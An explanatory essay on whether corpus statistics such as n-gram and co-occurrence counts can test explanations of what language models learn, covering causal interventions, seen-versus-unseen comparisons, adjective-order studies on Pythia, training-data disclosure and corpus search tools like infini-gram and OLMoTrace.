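# Whether corpus statistics can test explanations of what language models learn

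## What corpus statistics are and what they are asked to explain

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, called its corpus. Given the words "The capital of France is", most models continue with "Paris". The model may have learned a fact about France, which would also let it answer correctly when the question is worded differently. Or it may have learned only that "France" and "Paris" often appear together, in which case it would fill in "Paris" for a missing city in almost any sentence about France.

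Researchers often approach such questions with corpus statistics, which are numbers computed from a body of text, such as how often a word occurs, how often one phrase follows another, or how many documents mention both of two names. In the Paris example, a match between these numbers and a model's answer is not enough to conclude that the numbers explain the answer, because we would expect the same count and the same answer under both accounts. A corpus with many sentences stating that Paris is the capital of France also has many sentences containing both names.

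In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) found that, in Wikipedia and a collection of books, Paris appeared in the same sentence as France 31,535 times and in the same sentence as Germany 3,042 times. They tested BERT-family models, which fill in a blank in a sentence, and allowed only answers that fit some other question about capitals. When given "Pais is not the capital of" plus a blank, the answer was still "France". A model would give this answer if it relied on which names appear together and ignored the rest of the sentence, or if it had learned the fact but handled the word "not" badly.

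BERT models are several generations old, but the difficulty persists in newer models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested models on facts such as (France, capital-of, Paris) using several tasks, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and negated multiple choice. Facts that emerged on sentence completion also emerged on the other tasks at rates of 62% to 94%. For facts that emerged on either form of multiple choice, the rates were only 3% to 42%, excluding statement verification, where rates were high regardless of the starting task. How much one correct answer shows about what a model has learned therefore depends a good deal on how the question was asked.

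### Tokens, n-grams and next-token training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. "Capital of France" is a 3-gram, or trigram; a sequence of two is a bigram, and a single word or token is a unigram. Two terms co-occur when they appear in the same window, sentence or document, in either order and with anything in between. "Paris is the capital of France" and "She left France for Paris" each add one to the co-occurrence count of "Paris" and "France", though only the first says that Paris is the capital. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rewriting History* that their own use of co-occurrence to find relevant documents can produce such spurious matches.

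At each position in the corpus during training, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every candidate next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next would have received a slightly higher probability. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over the corpus.

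Between input and output, the model encodes each word or passage as a long vector of numbers, called a representation. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A researcher can replay a stretch of training from a checkpoint, either exactly or with some of the text changed, given the state of the training procedure at that moment and the text that came next in its original order.

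### Estimating the next word by counting

Long before neural networks, engineers built language models directly from counts. An n-gram model rests on the assumption that only the last n−1 words matter for the next one. Its basic estimate is a ratio:

P(next word | context) = count(context, next word) / count(context)

The numerator is the number of times the next word comes directly after the context, and the denominator is the number of times the context occurs. Suppose the context "capital of France is" occurs 20 times in a small corpus.

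| Next word | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 14 | 0.70 |
| a | 3 | 0.15 |
| the | 2 | 0.10 |
| not | 1 | 0.05 |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of context. If the word "is" occurs 10,000 times in the same corpus and "Paris" follows it 15 times, the bigram estimate for "Paris" is 0.0015. Longer contexts are more informative but quickly become too rare to give reliable estimates. If "capital of Chad is" occurs once, followed by "a", the estimate gives "a" a probability of 1 and "N'Djamena" a probability of 0. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^20 possible 5-grams, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

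*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij et al., 2024) reviews the standard repairs, known as smoothing. The simplest adds a small amount to every count, including those of n-grams that never occur. Another mixes the estimate from a long context with estimates from shorter ones, so the estimate for what follows "capital of Chad is" also uses the counts for "Chad is" and "is". Smoothing matters for any comparison with a neural model because two researchers who count the same corpus but smooth differently will get different "corpus frequencies" for the rare cases that interest them most.

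### Why training pulls a model towards the counts

The training objective rewards a neural language model for matching these ratios, although nobody programs it to compute them. For example, "Paris" follows 14 of the 20 occurrences of "capital of France is", and the other 6 continuations can be grouped together as "not Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, the total penalty over the 20 occurrences is 14 × 0.357 + 6 × 1.204, or about 12.2. At a probability of 0.5 the total is 13.9, and at 0.9 it is 15.3. The total is lowest at 0.7, the observed frequency.

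The same holds in general. The total penalty for one context equals

count(context) × (H + D)

where H is the entropy of the observed next-word frequencies and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those frequencies to the model's probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. H depends on the text alone. All the model can reduce is D, and the best it can do is to reproduce the frequencies. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this as a lemma: for a fixed context, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy is the histogram of what followed that context in the data. The factor in front explains why frequency matters so much. As Malagutti and colleagues show for n-gram models, the mismatch in each context enters the total in proportion to that context's count, so a mismatch in a context that occurs 20,000 times weighs a thousand times as much as the same mismatch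 in one that occurs 20 times.

However, the lemma assumes that the predictor can set its probabilities for each context separately. A neural network can't do this because it uses the same parameters for every context, so an adjustment made on "capital of Italy is" also shifts the probabilities after "capital of France is". Another gap, which Nguyen (2024) points out in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, is that a bigram model learns from isolated pairs of tokens, whereas a language model almost always receives a token inside a much longer passage and learns to predict from the whole passage. Nguyen trained two versions of a model on short children's stories, one in the usual way and one that could use only a single token of context. The restricted version came much closer to the bigram frequencies, and both versions matched them better for tokens that occurred more often.

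The counts therefore constrain a model's predictions more tightly when the context is common. Nguyen sampled about six thousand 7-token contexts from the stories and measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the count ratio, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance shrank as contexts became more frequent. For contexts that occurred only once, it varied widely; some predictions were close to the ratio and others barely overlapped with it. In later work on larger models, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracked three architectures, with up to 12 billion parameters, during training. Predictions first followed single-word frequency and then n-grams of increasing length, while drifting away from the shorter ones, so which count a model resembles depends partly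 on when in training it is measured.

For a context that never occurs in training, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The model still outputs probabilities, but the argument above doesn't determine them. They may depend on a shorter context, on the names that usually appear with those in the prompt, or on a regularity learned from other countries and their capitals. Rival explanations of a model's behaviour disagree mostly about these contexts, where the simple count is least informative.

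### Description and explanation

A description matches what a model does, whatever produced the behaviour. An explanation accounts for why the behaviour arises and lets us predict when it will occur. Nguyen makes nearly the same distinction and classes his own results as descriptions, because he chose the n-gram rule closest to each of the model's predictions after seeing the prediction, without explaining why that rule should apply rather than another.

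Predicting a result in advance is a demanding test of an explanation, but passing it is not enough. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI should predict what training will produce, and they count scaling laws, which forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, as a notable success. They also concede that one could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. A corpus count that forecasts which facts a model will get right could likewise predict without explaining. The claim that a model answers "Paris" because "Paris" and "France" often co-occur starts to look like an explanation once someone commits to its awkward consequences, for instance that the model will name the wrong city for any country that appears in more sentences with another city than with its capital.

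### Matching, causing and computing

That sentence about Paris also runs together claims that need different evidence:

- The statistic matches the behaviour. Across many countries, the more often a country and its capital co-occur, the more often the model names the capital.
- The statistic in the training text caused the behaviour. Had the names co-occurred less, training would have produced a model that answers differently.
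- The model computes the behaviour in a certain way. On reading the prompt, it retrieves the city most strongly associated with "France" and makes no use of "capital".

Observational evidence, which comes from training text and models as they are, with nothing changed by the researcher, is enough to establish a match. The most literal kind is finding a model's own words in its corpus. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches trillions of tokens within seconds for verbatim matches to a model's output. The paper describes the system cautiously, as a way to explore where models "may have learned" a sequence of words. Correlations between counts and answers are also observational evidence and need to be interpreted with the same caution.

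A match between a corpus statistic and a model's behaviour doesn't show that one caused the other, because there may be confounders, factors that affect both. For example, writers mention Paris and France together because Paris is the capital, and for the same reason they write sentences that state this fact. If the model learned from those sentences, its answers would still rise and fall with co-occurrence, even though co-occurrence wasn't the cause. Corpus statistics can also be confounded with each other. Michaelov and colleagues found that one of their measures of how similar a word is in meaning to its context correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with the word's frequency, so part of any apparent effect of meaning could be an effect of frequency.

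The direct way to test a cause is to intervene by changing the training text, then train a model on it and see what changes in the model. For example, *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models fail on certain grammatical constructions because they see too few examples. The study added synthetic documents demonstrating one construction, which made up about 1% of the training data, and kept the architecture, the settings and the total amount of text the same. Nadkarni and colleagues, who edited documents and retrained on them to study factual knowledge, explain that a statistic has a causal effect if changing it measurably changes the behaviour, even if it is not the only cause and the behaviour does not disappear.

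Even an intervention can fail to show whether a model learned a fact from names appearing together or from sentences stating the fact. Separating "Paris" from "France" throughout a corpus also removes every sentence that states the fact in those words. If the model then fails, something in those sentences mattered, but it could have been the pairing or the statement. To distinguish the two, one would have to remove the statements and leave the names together. The word "caused" is also ambiguous, as Biderman and colleagues point out about tracing behaviour to training examples. Text seen late in training has more influence than text seen early, so a document's effect in one training run can differ from its effect across runs that shuffle the order.

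A claim about computation needs evidence from inside the model. One established method is causal tracing, which *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains with the prompt "The capital of Canada is". The researcher adds noise to the representation of the subject, "Canada", until the model no longer outputs "Ottawa", then copies pieces of the undisturbed internal state back in, one layer and position at a time. If the answer returns, the restored piece is sufficient to recover the fact. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises early work in which the strongest effects came from the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

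Such a result describes the finished model and does not show how the corpus shaped it. Biderman and colleagues make this complaint about most research on model internals, which in their view establishes what a model computes but not why training produced that computation. Editing the internals cannot easily replace retraining either, since, as Elazar and colleagues note, there is no simple way to erase one pair of names from a trained model. An explanation can also be right about what caused an answer but wrong about how the model computes it. Frequent co-occurrence might have led training to produce a lookup that does depend on the word "capital", and then co-occurrence would have caused the answer "Paris" even though the model does not compute it by association alone.

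## Stating rival explanations so that counts could separate them

People who explain a model's behaviour often say that it memorised the answer, that it uses a shallow association or that it learned a general rule. These are only labels until somebody works out what each one implies about the relation between a count and the behaviour. The order of English adjectives makes a good example. Speakers say "big red car" and find "red big car" odd, and language models mostly prefer the same order. The three accounts of that preference have different consequences:

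- If the model memorised phrases, it should choose well among phrases that occurred in its training text and do no better than a coin toss on the rest. The count that matters is the count of the exact phrase.
- If the model uses a shallow association, it might place next to the noun whichever adjective is more strongly tied to that noun. The whole phrase need not have occurred, and the model should choose the odd order whenever the association points that way.
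- If the model learned a rule such as "size before colour", it should do about as well on new phrases as on familiar ones with similar adjectives, and the count of the phrase should make little difference.

"Memorised" needs the most careful definition because researchers use the word for different things. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines memorisation separately for each training string and measures learning on unseen strings from the same language. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses "distributional memorization" for the rank correlation between a model's probabilities and those of an n-gram model built from the corpus. By that measure, a model that follows the rule "size before colour" would also count as memorising, because the people who wrote the corpus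 followed the rule and the n-gram counts reflect it.

Rival explanations are easiest to separate when they predict opposite results. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found such a case in shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, and drew the accuracy curve that each explanation implies. If a model works step by step and sometimes slips, its accuracy should be lowest at a shift of 13, because larger shifts are quicker to decode by counting the other way. Memorisation should instead produce a peak at 13, by far the most common shift in web text because forums use it to hide spoilers. Accuracy fell as shifts got longer and recovered towards 25, but it also spiked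 at 13. GPT-4's accuracy also rose from 26% to 70% when the answer was a likely word instead of an unlikely string. No single explanation could produce this pattern. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, but the 2026 version of the adjective study described below also finds a mixture of memory and generalisation.

### The likelihood ratio

How far a result should shift our opinion between two explanations, H1 and H2, depends on how probable each made it:

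likelihood ratio = P(evidence | H1) / P(evidence | H2)

The numerator is the probability of the result if H1 is true, and the denominator is its probability if H2 is true. We multiply our prior odds of H1 against H2 by this ratio to get the odds we should hold after seeing the result.

Suppose a model either memorised adjective phrases or learned a rule for ordering adjectives. We start from even odds and use invented numbers. If the model memorised phrases, it is very likely, say 0.9, that it will usually prefer whichever order is more common in the corpus. If it learned the rule, this is nearly as likely, say 0.8, because writers follow the rule too. Finding this preference gives a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability of memorisation from 50% to 53%. Now suppose we test the model on phrases absent from its training text, again starting from even odds. If the probability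 of chance performance is 0.9 under memorisation and 0.1 under the rule, finding it gives a ratio of 9 and raises the probability of memorisation to 90%. If the model succeeds instead, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 and the probability falls to 10%.

Nineteen independent results of the weaker sort would be needed to match one of the stronger sort, and in practice the weaker results are rarely independent. Nineteen correlations between one model and one corpus mostly reflect the same fact, that the text follows the pattern.

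The ratio also exposes explanations that would fit any result. The probabilities of success and failure on unseen phrases must add up to 1 under each hypothesis, so someone who would accept either outcome as a sign of memorisation has to assign each a probability of about 0.5. Neither outcome then supports memorisation much. The ratio also compares only two hypotheses. If failure on unseen phrases has a probability of 0.9 under both memorisation and shallow association, it is evidence against the rule but does not separate the other two explanations.

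### Comparing seen and unseen items

The most useful design, which follows from the stronger example, is to compare a model's performance on items that occurred in training with its performance on similar items that did not. The gap would be large if the model had only memorised, and small or absent if it had learned a rule.

Comparable seen and unseen phrases are hard to find in natural text, because unseen phrases tend to contain rarer words, and a model may do worse on them for that reason alone. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with an artificial language in which each sequence has one token from each of six ten-token classes. Five classes always appear in the same order, and the sixth comes before or after them. The five ordered classes allow 100,000 different five-token cores, and the training set contains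 a random sample of these, so seen and unseen strings differ only by chance. Under the paper's hypothesis that models generalise from the very start of training, they need not give unseen grammatical strings lower probabilities than seen ones at that stage.

"Unseen" is also ambiguous, because an exact string can be absent from a corpus while close variants are present. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a corpus the 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model on the remainder. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had remained in the corpus, and some passages were predictable, such as sequences that count upwards. When the researchers also filtered out approximate matches,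 the figure fell to about 1%. Someone who had checked only for exact matches could have attributed the 40% to generalisation.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a sequence as seen if the training text contains anything within a chosen edit distance of it. This works for long passages, but for short phrases it has a problem that no choice of distance will fix. "Big blue car" is one word away from "big red car" and is also the sort of example from which a model would learn "size before colour", so excluding near variants would exclude the evidence for the rule.

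The opposite mistake is to attribute every correct answer on an item from the training data to memory. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of a continuation given its opening by the probability of the continuation on its own. Ordinary prose tends to score low because the continuation was fairly likely anyway. Boilerplate, web addresses and text on niche topics score high, and memory is the better explanation for those.

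### Adjective order in the Pythia models

Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, applied the seen/unseen design to adjectives. They used Pythia, a family of fully open models (released with their training text, the order of that text and their checkpoints). The models were trained on the Pile, a corpus of about 300 billion tokens. An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), used a different test set, which matters for the figures below.

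The researchers collected noun phrases with two adjectives from books, Wikipedia and transcribed speech, then swapped the adjectives in each. The model's preference is a difference of log probabilities:

preference = log P(big red car) − log P(red big car)

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the order the writer used. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.3 means that this order is about ten times as probable as the reverse. The researchers took the measurement twice, once with only "The" before the phrase and once with the original sentence leading up to it. They expressed the corpus counts in the same way, as log count(big red) − log count(red big), for direct comparison. They treated the writer's order as the correct one, which is imperfect because the collection includes phrases such as "wooden old chairs".

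The table gives the percentage of phrases for which each measure picks the writer's order.

| Measure | Thesis (2,678 phrases) | 2026 revision (9,396 phrases) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters, phrase alone | 91.6 | 88.1 |
| The same model with the sentence | 94.1 | 91.7 |
| Pile bigram counts ("big red") | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| Pile trigram counts ("big red car") | 87.6 | 76.7 |
| Pile counts of the first adjective against the second | 60.5 | 55.2 |

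The bigram counts choose the writer's order almost as often as the model does (87% against 88%), but this doesn't show that they explain the model's preferences. Any two measures with those accuracies must both be right on at least three quarters of the phrases, however they work. The rank correlation between the counts and the model's preferences is more informative because it compares the two directly. It is 0.56 in the revision, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The counts clearly matter, but they leave much of the variation in the strength of the model's preferences unexplained. Four newer models, among them OLMo 3 and Qwen3, chose the writer's order in 89% to 91% of cases.

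The figure of 87.6% is the accuracy of the trigram counts on the older set of phrases, not the model's accuracy on trigrams that never occur in the Pile. Jumelet attributes the drop from 90.3% for bigrams to the many trigrams that are missing from the Pile, for which the counts favour neither order. In the larger set, where the counts' accuracy falls to 76.7%, the model picks the writer's order for at least 11% of the phrases, or about 1,000, where the trigram counts do not. Memory for whole phrases can't explain those cases, but memory for the adjective pair could, since the bigram "big red" may be common even if "big red car" never occurs.

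Testing memory for pairs requires pairs that the model was not trained on, but only 39 of the 9,396 pairs were absent from the Pile, the finished models' training data. Jumelet and colleagues therefore tested checkpoints from earlier in training. They went through the first tenth of training batch by batch, recorded when each pair first appeared, and at each checkpoint selected the pairs that had not yet appeared in either order. On these pairs, with the sentence supplied, models of 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters chose the writer's order up to about 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from memory for exact pairs alone.

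Accuracy on unseen pairs then declined as training went on. This didn't necessarily mean the models were losing the ability, because the pairs still unseen were probably the hardest. According to the thesis, about 6% of the pairs were still unseen around batch 2,000 and 1.3% at batch 14,000. The same selection complicates the comparison with seen pairs. The models did better on pairs seen once, as a group, than on pairs never seen. That could be an effect of exposure, but the 27 pairs that appeared exactly once in the first tenth of training showed no clear improvement at the moment of exposure.

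### Which explanations survive

Neither memory for whole phrases nor memory for exact pairs is a complete explanation. Simple associations also do poorly. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest. Putting the adjective with the higher PMI next to the noun matches the writer's order only 62.4% of the time. The thesis also reports that at least one of three predictors (PMI, word length and the subjectivity of the adjective) gives the right order for 93.1% of the phrases with the necessary ratings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at least one of three coin tosses would be right 87.5% of the time.

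A study of a neighbouring pattern gives more reason to doubt the association explanation. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, trained models on text without noun phrases that combine demonstratives, numerals and adjectives, and found that the models still preferred orders like "two fluffy dogs" in 70% to 76% of cases. On average, adjectives have the highest PMI with their nouns and demonstratives the lowest, which matches the usual English order, as a PMI explanation would predict. But in individual phrases, PMI agreed with the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. The researchers treated a run of adjectives as a single block, so their result does not bear directly on "big red" versus "red big".

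A fixed rule isn't enough to explain the order of adjectives either. In an example from the thesis, a Pythia model gives "red small houses" a slightly higher probability than "small red houses" after a mention of somebody's favourite colour, and the reverse after a mention of their favourite size. A rule that always puts size first would predict the same order both times, and so would the bigram counts.

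The remaining explanation is that the models' preferences depend strongly on pair frequencies, but also on something that carries over to new pairs and responds to context. That could be an abstract grouping of adjectives into classes or a resemblance to particular pairs the model has seen, so that having seen "big blue" helps with "big red". The study can't separate these, because its unseen pairs resembled plenty of pairs the models had seen. It also set no threshold for how much success on new pairs would count as generalisation. The thesis describes a peak of about 85% as "limited" generalisation, while the abstract of the revision says, based on much the same result, that models generalise "robustly".

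### What to write down before counting

A researcher can avoid that ambiguity by writing down four things before looking at any counts: the rival explanations, the exact statistic, the direction in which each explanation predicts behaviour will change as the statistic increases, and the result that would count against each explanation. The order of words in a pair is a convenient example. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, asked whether models choose "radio and television" over "television and radio" because that order is more common in their training text, or because of an abstract preference, such as one for putting short words before long ones. The statistic would be the count of each order in the model's own training text. Suppose the orders below are the more common ones.

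| Word pair | If the model follows the counts | If it puts short words first |
|---|---|---|
| radio and television | radio first | radio first |
| father and son | father first | son first |
| a pair that never occurs in either order | no preference | shorter word first |

The pairs in the first row can't separate the rival accounts, and a test set made up mostly of such pairs would give a likelihood ratio close to 1 no matter how many it contained. If models consistently preferred "son and father", that would count against the frequency account, while showing no preference on new pairs would count against the abstract one. If models say "father and son" and also put the shorter word first in new pairs, neither account is enough on its own, and a mixture of the two becomes the natural hypothesis.

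The prediction should cover the strength of the preference as well as its direction. A model that reproduces the counts should prefer the more common order far more strongly when the counts split 95:5 than when they split 60:40. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with web corpora in eight languages and found that the models matched the usual order more reliably than the degree of preference. In Indonesian and Turkish, for example, many predictions favored the usual order, but with a probability far from its corpus frequency. The corpora were substitutes for the models' real training text, so part of the mismatch may come from differences between the two.

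## Choosing a corpus and counting in it

A corpus statistic can explain what a model learned only if it describes the text the model processed in training. The published corpus may differ from that text, even for the Pythia models, whose developers released everything. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the Pile as 334 billion tokens, but each model trained on only about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth of the corpus may never have reached it. The developers also trained a second set of models on a 207-billion-token copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Training went through this copy about one and a half times, so a phrase that occurs once in it may have reached the model once or twice. The developers advise researchers to count from the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, instead of from the corpus files.

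Many corpora also contain duplicate text. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that 139 million of the Pile's 211 million documents have at least one exact copy, partly because the Pile's makers repeated the sources they valued. Keeping one copy of each document would remove about 74 million documents, more than a third of the total.

Filtering can change a count even more. C4, a web corpus, excludes pages that contain words from a blocklist. Elazar and colleagues found 47 mentions of one category of offensive terms in C4, compared with about 85 million in the Pile, which is less than twice as large. An estimate of a C4-trained model's exposure to these words based on ordinary web pages would be too high by several orders of magnitude.

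The order of the text matters when a researcher studies a checkpoint, because the count should include only the text used in training up to that point. For a finished assistant, the count should also include the later stages of training. The training text for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant contains 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for mid-training and 1.6 billion for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The post-training text adds little to the total, but it can contain the relevant passage. When an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, *OLMoTrace* found one step of the calculation word for word in the post-training text.

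### Which models release their training text

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining. For 27 of them, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek releases, the developers published the finished model but little of what went into it. These scored between 1 and 10. Of the 27, 23 disclosed the amount of training text, but none documented the data well enough to replicate it. The other 14, among them OLMo 2, OLMo 3, K2 and Marin, scored between 14 and 18, and all came with replicable data and training code. Newer releases are not always better documented. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Meta named the sources and proportions of the first Llama's training text but gave no equivalent breakdown for later versions.

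Fewer families have closely spaced public checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia, and the Amber and Crystal models from the LLM360 project. Two more models with public checkpoints came out in autumn 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with its data mixtures, training code and checkpoints from every major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists downloadable versions of all its training datasets, and its developers have published the major checkpoints. A complete list of datasets is enough to count over the whole of training, but counting up to a particular checkpoint also requires the order in which the data was used.

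When a model's training text is undisclosed, researchers can't reliably compare seen and unseen items. The model may have been trained on a phrase that is missing from every public corpus, and a phrase that is common on the web may have been filtered out of the training text. Researchers can still compute correlations, but only with counts from some other text.

### Substitute corpora

Researchers who study models with undisclosed training data usually count in an open corpus and hope that it resembles the real one. The choice of corpus can change how common a phrase appears to be. In the documentation for the search tool infini-gram, *API Endpoint* gives 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the first Llama's training text. The page of the same name for another search tool, infini-gram mini, gives 3,202,538 in DCLM and 893,632 in a single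 web crawl from 2025. Per gigabyte, the phrase appears about 420 times in RedPajama, 190 times in DCLM and 100 times in the 2025 crawl.

Such a difference is harmless if it changes every item's count by the same proportion. If the substitute contained half as many mentions of every university, the ranking of the universities and the ratios between their counts would stay the same, and so would any correlation computed from ranks or logarithms. Uneven differences cause problems, for example when the substitute has many academic pages and few sports pages.

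Counts of common words are fairly safe to take from a substitute corpus. Elazar and colleagues compared the most common words of ten corpora and found that the six general ones, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama, were quite similar. Whole documents overlap much less. C4 and the English part of a later corpus, mC4, both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, yet documents from C4 make up only 0.04% of mC4's English text. The researchers suspect that formatting differences prevent exact matches, so the true overlap is probably larger. Still, a substitute that gives a good estimate for "university" could give a poor one for a rare name whose count depends on a few pages.

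Researchers can estimate the error from using a substitute corpus by testing a fully open model. They can count the same items in its real training text and in the substitute, correlate the logarithms of the two counts, and repeat the main analysis with each set of counts. If the relation between frequency and behaviour holds with the real counts but disappears with the substitute, a null result for a closed model is only weak evidence against such a relation. Researchers can also check whether counts from several substitutes agree, but this is weaker evidence because corpora drawn from the same web crawls can share the same gaps.

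### How the search tools work

What's In My Big Data, the platform behind the figures on duplicates and offensive terms, can count or search. To count, it splits the corpus among many processors, counts each part, and adds up the results. The counts are exact when the table of possible values fits in memory. There are too many different 10-grams for that, so the platform converts each to a short numerical code and counts the codes. Two 10-grams sometimes receive the same code, so the counts for the most common ones are upper limits. To search, the platform uses an index that lists the documents containing each word. Searches can combine words with AND and OR, but they find only exact matches, so they miss paraphrases.

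Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a tool that counts n-grams of any length without a table of n-grams. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat saw the dog", the list would be:

| Text starting at the position | Position |
|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
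| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

All occurrences of an n-gram are next to each other in this list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the count from their positions. It finds each entry by repeatedly halving the stretch of the list where the entry could be, which takes only about 40 halvings for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The length of the n-gram hardly affects the time needed. Liu and colleagues found that counting an n-gram of 1,000 tokens took about as long as counting one of two tokens.

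Co-occurrence is harder to count, because the program must combine two lists of positions. By default, an AND query in infini-gram accepts terms up to 100 tokens apart. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random sample of 50,000 documents and estimates the count. The documentation warns that this can produce a count of zero for ordinary pairs such as "birds" and "oil". A zero for two common names therefore does not prove that they never co-occur.

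*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage by compressing the text and keeping only part of the suffix array. It reconstructs the missing pieces during a search, which makes queries slower. The newer tool also indexes raw bytes instead of tokens, so its counts do not depend on a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

OLMoTrace uses an infini-gram index to find the longest stretches of a model's reply that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps the stretches made up of the least common tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the conversation. Because the system selects unusual stretches and caps the number of documents, its output does not measure how often a passage appeared in training or how much of a reply was memorised.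 It can also miss the source of a passage that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but it was far worse at ranking the true source first on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because the new names broke up the matches.

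These are the sizes and speeds that the tools' developers report:

| Tool | Text searched | Time | Size of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | 35 terabytes, ten corpora | from about a minute to 12 hours per analysis of C4 | about 2 times the text |
| infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | about 0.02 seconds per n-gram count | 7 bytes per token |
| infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | under 0.4 seconds for short strings, up to 25 for 1,000 bytes | 0.44 times the text |
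| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds per reply | uses an infini-gram index |

### One fact, seven counts

Even with the right corpus and an exact tool, there is no single count for a fact. Take the fact that Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, and an invented corpus of eight documents:

1. Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills.
2. Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills. (A copy on another website.)
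3. Josh Allen threw two touchdowns. The Buffalo Bills won.
4. JOSH ALLEN SIGNS WITH BUFFALO BILLS
5. Joshua Allen joined the Bills in 2018.
6. Josh Allen was born in 1996. The quarterback joined Buffalo in 2018.
7. Josh Allen, a carpenter, watched the Buffalo Bills lose.
8. Allen Street in Buffalo is closed.

| What is counted | Matching documents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence in document 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
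| "Josh Allen" and "Buffalo Bills" in one sentence | 1, 2, 7 | 3 |
| The same names in one document | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 |
| The same, ignoring capitals | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5 |
| The same, with the aliases "Joshua Allen", "Allen", "Bills" and "Buffalo" | all | 8 |
| The player and the team, however named | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| The same, without duplicates | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |

Two of the methods give a count of 5, but they agree on only three documents. A document can also match without stating the fact, as document 3 does.

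**Window.** A sentence window misses document 3, while a document window can count many unrelated names as co-occurring. The longest document in the Pile, for example, is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. The length of the model's training sequences suggests a sensible maximum. Pythia models train on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so two names 10,000 tokens apart never appear in the same sequence.

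**Names and meanings.** Aliases recover documents 5 and 6 but also bring in the street. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by labelling the people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia. The labels come from hyperlinks and two programs, one that identifies whether "Buffalo" means the city or the team, and another that identifies what phrases like "the team" refer to. Precision, the share of returned passages that mention the right thing, stayed above 97% in searches based on these labels but fell as low as 27% in string searches.

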